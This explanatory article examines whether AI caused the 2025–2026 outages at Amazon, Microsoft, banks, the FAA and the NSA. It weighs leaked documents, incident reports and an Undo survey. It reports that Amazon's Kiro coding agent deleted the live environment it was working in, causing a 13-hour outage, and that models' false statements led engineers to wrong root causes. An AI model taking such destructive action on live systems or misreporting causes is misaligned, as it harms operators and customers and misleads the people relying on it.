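The operator of a large online service can usually trace a failure to the change that triggered it and look up who or what made that change, but operators seldom publish this information. The 2026 argument over whether AI was breaking important services therefore relied mostly on leaked notes, short company statements and guesswork. Amazon acknowledged that an AI tool had a part in two of its failures, but neither Amazon nor any organization hit by the November 2026 outages has publicly blamed AI-written code.

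### Four ways AI can contribute to an outage

People use the phrase "AI outage" for failures with different causes, and each cause needs a different precaution:

| Cause | What happens | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written code | A model writes a faulty line, which fails later in ordinary use | Review and realistic tests before release |
| AI advice | A person asks a model what to do and acts on a wrong answer | Checking the answer against a current source |
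| AI acting on live systems | An agent changes or deletes part of a running system | Narrow permissions and a person's approval |
| Haste caused by AI discoveries | AI finds many old flaws, and staff rush to install the fixes | Installing in stages, with time to test |

Of these causes, AI-written code is the most likely to leave a latent defect in software that runs no AI. An agent that deletes part of a live system usually does its damage at once, and staff soon notice. A rushed fix for a flaw that an AI found may involve no model error, because the flaw may be real and a person may have written the fix. An outage can also have two of these causes, as when a model writes the rushed fix and gets it wrong.

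Much of the disagreement about Amazon comes from the difference between "AI-written code" and an "AI-assisted change". An AI-assisted change is any change to software or its settings in which a person used AI for code, advice or instructions. A company can therefore truthfully deny that AI-written code caused an outage that began with an AI-assisted change.

### Amazon's outages of December 2025 and March 2026

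The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had lost one of its services for 13 hours in December 2025. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, fix a problem on a live system, and the agent deleted the environment it was working in to rebuild it. The service was Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, and the outage affected only one region in mainland China. Customers' own servers and databases kept running.

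Amazon called this a user error, not an AI error. The engineer's account had broader permissions than it should have, and Amazon argued that any other tool, or a person typing commands, could have done the same damage with them. That is true, but the permissions only made the deletion possible. They don't explain why the agent deleted a working environment, which a careful engineer might not have done. Amazon later said it had made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

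*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes four high-severity incidents on Amazon's retail website in a single week in March 2026. On March 5, shoppers could not check out, open their accounts or see prices for about six hours. At the time, Amazon attributed the outage to a software deployment. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the store's infrastructure, then used a weekly meeting to examine what had gone wrong.

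Reporters at the Financial Times and CNBC obtained internal documents about that meeting, and Amazon disputed much of what they wrote:

| Question | Internal documents, as reported | Amazon's public reply |
|---|---|---|
| How many incidents involved AI? | "GenAI-assisted changes" were a factor in a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025 | Only one |
| Did AI-written code cause any? | Not specified | No |
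| Are there new approval rules? | Senior engineers must approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level staff | No new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools |
| What was the meeting? | A "deep dive" into the failures | A routine weekly review |

Someone deleted the phrase "GenAI-assisted changes" from the document before the meeting. The Financial Times saw a version with the phrase and a later one without it. Roytburg treats the deleted words as the real explanation for why the website kept breaking, but whoever deleted them may have been removing an embarrassing fact or may have checked the incidents and found the claim wrong or too broad. Nobody outside Amazon knows who made the edit or why.

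The two accounts of AI's role can also both be true. The document covered months of incidents, while Amazon's "only one" may refer to the recent ones the press was asking about. And attributing incidents to AI-assisted changes doesn't establish that a model wrote any of the code.

Amazon said that in the one incident it accepted as AI-related, an engineer asked an agent for help and followed its answer, which the agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki page. Amazon has not said what the advice was or which of the four incidents it caused. An engineer who read the page directly could have made the same mistake, but might have noticed its date or a reference to a retired system. Participants in the Stanford trial who pasted in finished functions probably missed warnings in the documentation in the same way.

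The approval rules are still in dispute. According to CNBC, Treadwell wrote that the company had not fully established best practices and safeguards for generative AI, and that it would add "controlled friction" to deployments affecting the most critical parts of the store. If the friction applies to every change in those parts, made with or without AI, Amazon can add checks and still truthfully deny having a special rule for AI users. The peer review at AWS doesn't settle the question, because it concerns a different part of the company and followed the December outage. Amazon says AWS was not involved in the March incidents.

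### How a July update brought down Microsoft 365 in November

On the morning of November 12, 2026, Microsoft began investigating problems with Teams and Exchange Online, its email service for organizations. The outage spread around the world and lasted about 24 hours. Staff at Britain's National Health Service lost email and Teams, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365*. Castro (2026) reports in *Microsoft declared a "code red." Here's what that actually means* that a Microsoft executive told employees the outage had disrupted customers more than any earlier incident in Exchange Online's history.

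Microsoft sent customers a preliminary incident report on November 15. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes the report, and *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (Slashdot, 2026) includes a long extract from The Register that quotes it. The report traces the failure to an update Microsoft prepared in July for its gateway servers, which carry users' traffic to services such as email. The update passed its load tests and ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

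The defect was a case of lock contention. A program that handles many requests at once uses locks to stop two of them from changing the same data at the same time. While one request holds the lock, the others that need it wait. Suppose each request needs 200 microseconds of a processor core's time and holds the lock for 10 of them. The lock then limits the whole machine to 100,000 requests a second, however many cores it has. A machine with 8 cores can handle only 40,000 requests a second, so it never reaches the limit. One with 64 cores could otherwise handle 320,000, so under heavy load requests pile up behind the lock and fill the memory. If the waiting cores keep checking whether the lock is free, they use up processor time too.

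Those figures are invented, but they show how a test can miss such a defect. Microsoft admits in its report that its load tests "tended to focus on weaker hardware with fewer cores", and that contention is worse on newer machines, which have more cores. Charles Lamanna, the executive vice president who explained the outage in public, added that the simulated traffic in the company's labs was unlike real traffic, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Bug Behind Microsoft Outage Lurked Undetected in Data Centres Since July* (2026), a Bloomberg story.

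A separate problem the day before had taken almost 14% of the gateway's capacity out of service. Teams also switched its traffic to this gateway, which serves Exchange Online too. Microsoft says neither event alone would have caused a problem. The table uses invented figures for a gateway of 100 servers, where the defect makes any server stop responding once its load exceeds 90.

| Situation | Servers working | Total load | Load per server |
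|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 100 | 6,000 | 60 |
| 14 servers out | 86 | 6,000 | 70 |
| Teams traffic added | 100 | 7,800 | 78 |
| Both | 86 | 7,800 | 91 |

Only the combination exceeds the threshold. When the first server stops, its traffic moves to the other 85, which then carry 92 each. Every failure after that adds to the load on the rest. Engineers call this a cascading failure. In the real outage, more than 80% of the gateway servers were unresponsive at the worst point, less than two hours into the cascade by Constantin's account.

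Restarting the servers didn't help, because the waiting traffic overwhelmed them again as soon as they came back. Microsoft's automated recovery was not designed for such a broad failure. Operators normally undo a bad change by going back to the previous version or switching off the new feature, but Lamanna wrote that these methods could not quickly remove a defect that was already months old. Engineers had to write an update that restored the old behavior, then apply it to one group of servers after another, which took about 15 hours. They could probably have reversed the original update much faster if they had found the defect in its first week, so a latent defect can become harder to repair as well as harder to trace.

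A single defect in a shared gateway can also cause very widespread failures. In *Microsoft 365 Outage*, Millward (2026) cites the investment firm William Blair, which expects customers to reconsider whether the simplicity of using one supplier is worth the risk of a single point of failure.

### What Microsoft ruled out about AI

On November 13, with some customers still offline, Microsoft said the outage was a technical issue "not related to cyber or AI / agents". Read literally, the statement rules out AI-written code as a cause, but the pairing of "AI" with "agents" suggests that Microsoft was responding to a narrower suspicion that an agent had gone wrong on its live systems. Castro paraphrases the company as ruling out a cyberattack and AI agents, and does not mention AI-written code.

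The timing also weakens the denial, because Microsoft did not name the July defect until two days later. In the same statement as the denial, it blamed "an earlier network capacity upgrade" whose effects surfaced after a recent network change. Microsoft may already have identified the faulty code on November 13 and described it loosely, or it may have known only that no agent had made the recent change. A German headline from the following week, *Laut Microsoft hat der verstärkte Einsatz von KI nichts mit dem jüngsten* (2026), gives a broader denial, that Microsoft's increased use of AI had nothing to do with the outage. This would be stronger evidence if Microsoft said it after tracing the defect, but the headline may just paraphrase the earlier statement.

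The passages of the incident report quoted by Constantin and The Register describe what the faulty code in the July update did, why the tests missed it and how engineers repaired it, but not who wrote it. The public record therefore leaves open whether a person, a model, or a person with a model's help wrote the code.

Nothing in the published description suggests that a model wrote the change, and programmers were creating lock contention long before coding assistants existed. AI authorship still wouldn't be surprising. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, estimated in April 2025 that software wrote 20% to 30% of the code in the company's repositories, and coding assistants have improved a great deal since. Outsiders can't search for a coding assistant's signature, as the Georgia Tech lab does, because Microsoft has not published the commit.

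The defect reached customers because the load tests used machines with too few cores, and those tests would have missed it whether a person or a model wrote the code. Knowing which one wrote it would still help in judging how often coding models put defects into infrastructure software, and Microsoft could probably find out from its own records.

### Flights, banks and the National Security Agency

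Other systems failed within days of Microsoft's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted flights across the United States on November 13, in the longest nationwide ground stop since September 11, 2001. The following week, JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo had outages, and the National Security Agency (NSA) lost an internal communications system.

The published explanations differ. According to Walker's *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (2026), the FAA said that a flood of network traffic had destabilized older equipment. Hanna and Muldowney report in *Why is Everything Breaking?*, a newsletter critical of the AI industry, that officials finally blamed newly installed fiber-optic cable. The two accounts may describe one event, since a new cable can deliver traffic faster than old equipment can handle it. Neither account involves AI. Chase blamed an internal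 software bug that delayed transactions with other banks. United Airlines, which briefly delayed departures on November 16, cited only a technology problem.

AI more plausibly played a role in the failures at the banks and the NSA. According to Stanciuc, three people familiar with private talks told The Washington Sun that bank executives and the NSA had blamed the outages on rushed fixes for flaws that AI models had found in their systems. A congressional official told the paper that organizations were trying to push through many patches at once. Forlini (2026) reports in *'A failure of implementation'* that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, also linked the outages at the NSA and the banks to badly implemented patches.

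Those accounts may not be independent, because Warner's office and the newspaper's sources could be passing on the same briefings. They don't contradict Chase, since a patch can contain a bug. The reported explanation is that AI found the flaws and people hurried to patch them. The Washington Sun's phrase "AI-driven patches" could mean that models also wrote some of the patches, but this is unclear.

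The explanation fits the growth in patching, which has increased about eightfold at Microsoft alone. Bank of America has hired 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff, to fix flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model. If a bank installs 100 patches a month and each has a one in 1,000 chance of causing an outage, the bank has about a 10% chance of at least one outage that month. With 800 patches, the chance is 55%, even if staff test each one as carefully as before. If the rush also doubles the risk of each patch, the chance rises to 80%.

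Specialists disagree about whether this counts as a failure. Amit Shah, the head of the AI company InstaLILY, told Forlini that the person who approves a patch sees a recommendation but not the other systems the patch affects. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance considers the disruption a necessary phase, like closing a bridge to repair a crack, and expects it to ease as organizations fix the underlying problems. Whether he is right depends on whether the flaws were likely to be attacked soon. Delaying a patch for a flaw that nobody is exploiting does little harm, but a bank often can't tell in advance which flaws those are.

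Part of the alarm in November came from how close together the outages were. Walker reports that Downdetector, a site where people report service problems, received almost 6 million reports from the United States in the week to November 16, the most in any week for a year. Yet the previous 30 days had three major outages, compared with a typical five. If five outages a month happened at random times, about one week in nine would have three or more. A cluster like November's could therefore occur without a common cause, though these counts don't account for how severe the outages were.

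### Testing the case against AI-written code and staff cuts

Some people did not accept the official explanations. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin suggested on November 16 that AI systems that can write and change code might be contributing to the outages. In *Yes, all these tech outages are absolutely related*, Allen (2026), a principal engineer at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, argues that enthusiasm for AI has led executives to make bad decisions, led officials to weaken security, and made programmers less sharp. He admits approving code he should have reviewed more thoroughly.

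Allen's admission is useful evidence about code review, and it agrees with the trials in which programmers accepted flawed suggestions. But it concerns his own work, and connecting it to the November outages would require evidence that a model wrote the faulty code or that a reviewer at one of these organizations approved the code without proper checks.

Hindustan Times' *The big Microsoft outage, AI and a comprehension debt* (2026) raises a related concern, that agents write code faster than engineers can review or understand it. The article appeared on November 13, before Microsoft had named the July defect, so it could not have based its argument on the defect itself. The later details fit the argument only loosely. Engineers who don't understand their code would take longer to find a fault in it, and Microsoft's engineers did struggle, but even a well-understood program can be hard to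 repair when most of its servers are down.

The evidence linking the outage to staff cuts is also incomplete. *Microsoft Declares “Code Red” After Disastrous Outage* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Microsoft has laid off or pushed out thousands of workers over the past year and offered buyouts to 60,000 more. It also cites internal memos, reported by Reuters, in which a vice president compared the response to a "fog of war". Engineers exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 chats because the diagnostic data they needed was scattered across tracking systems. The cause given in the memos, as Landymore describes them, is the scattered data. A shortage of experienced staff could make such confusion worse, but nobody has shown that the people who knew the gateway had left.

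Claims Journal's *Microsoft Declares 'Code Red' After Historic Outage, Internal Memos Show* (2026) carries the Reuters story, which describes an effort to overhaul how Microsoft prevents and responds to major failures. Castro adds that an internal review looked at organizational and structural problems. If Microsoft published that review, it might show whether the loss of staff slowed the recovery.

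Hanna and Muldowney accept that AI-written code could have caused the outages, but they doubt outsiders would ever find out, because companies want to defend their investments in AI. They think a more likely cause is technical debt, the shortcuts and missing documentation that organizations leave behind when they prioritize speed. In their view, pressure to produce more with fewer people makes that debt worse, and a company can lose its knowledge of its own systems without releasing any faulty AI-written code.

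If companies would hide AI's role in an outage, as Hanna and Muldowney suggest, their silence is poor evidence that AI-written code wasn't involved, but it isn't evidence that it was. Companies do sometimes give details under pressure, as Amazon did when it described the agent's bad advice after its internal documents had leaked. Hanna and Muldowney want Congress to investigate the FAA's failure, and a public agency is a better place to look for an answer than a private bank.

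Liz Fong-Jones, a technical fellow at the software company Honeycomb, disagreed. She told Walker that the outages were cascading failures and had nothing to do with writing code or with using AI to ship it. She is right that cascading failures are a long-familiar pattern. But Microsoft's cascade began with a defect in code, and she has no more access to the record of who wrote that code than Microsoft's critics do.

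### Undo's survey of engineering leaders

A survey by Undo, a company that sells debugging tools, suggests that AI-related incidents are already common. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *AI code causes real world production outages* that Undo questioned 300 senior engineering leaders in July and August 2026, all at large American and British companies that develop mission-critical software. Of these, 81% linked at least one outage or other failure in live software over the previous six months to AI coding tools.

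The figure counts organizations with at least one incident, so the problem may be smaller than it suggests. A large company can have many incidents in six months, most of them small. If each company had 20, and each incident had an independent 8% chance of a link to AI, then 81% of the companies would have at least one linked incident. Companies with fewer incidents and a larger share linked to AI could produce the same figure. Undo's result therefore can't show what proportion of outages involve AI, or whether AI-written code fails more often than human code.

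"Linked to" is also vague and could cover a faulty line that a model wrote, bad advice that an engineer followed or an agent's action on a live system. The respondents were managers, who may not have traced the cause themselves. Undo also benefits if potential customers believe AI-written code is hard to debug. Still, the respondents' companies build trading platforms, networking systems and similar software, so even a modest share of AI-linked incidents would matter more there than in ordinary applications.

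Other answers suggest how defects get through. The leaders said 35% of AI-generated code reaches production before the engineers fully understand it. Their engineers spend an average of 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 hours producing code, and 79% of the leaders said their release cycles were no faster than before AI. It is hard to tell how much of the debugging is due to AI without figures from before these companies adopted coding assistants.

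AI can also prolong an outage it did not cause. In the same survey, 93% of the leaders said a model's false statement had led their engineers to the wrong root cause. Microsoft wants to resolve future global incidents within an hour, and Landymore reports that it plans to do this partly by giving engineers more AI agents for diagnosis. An agent that searches scattered records quickly could have saved hours in November, but engineers might have spent those hours on the wrong repair if it had confidently identified the network change as the cause instead of the July update.
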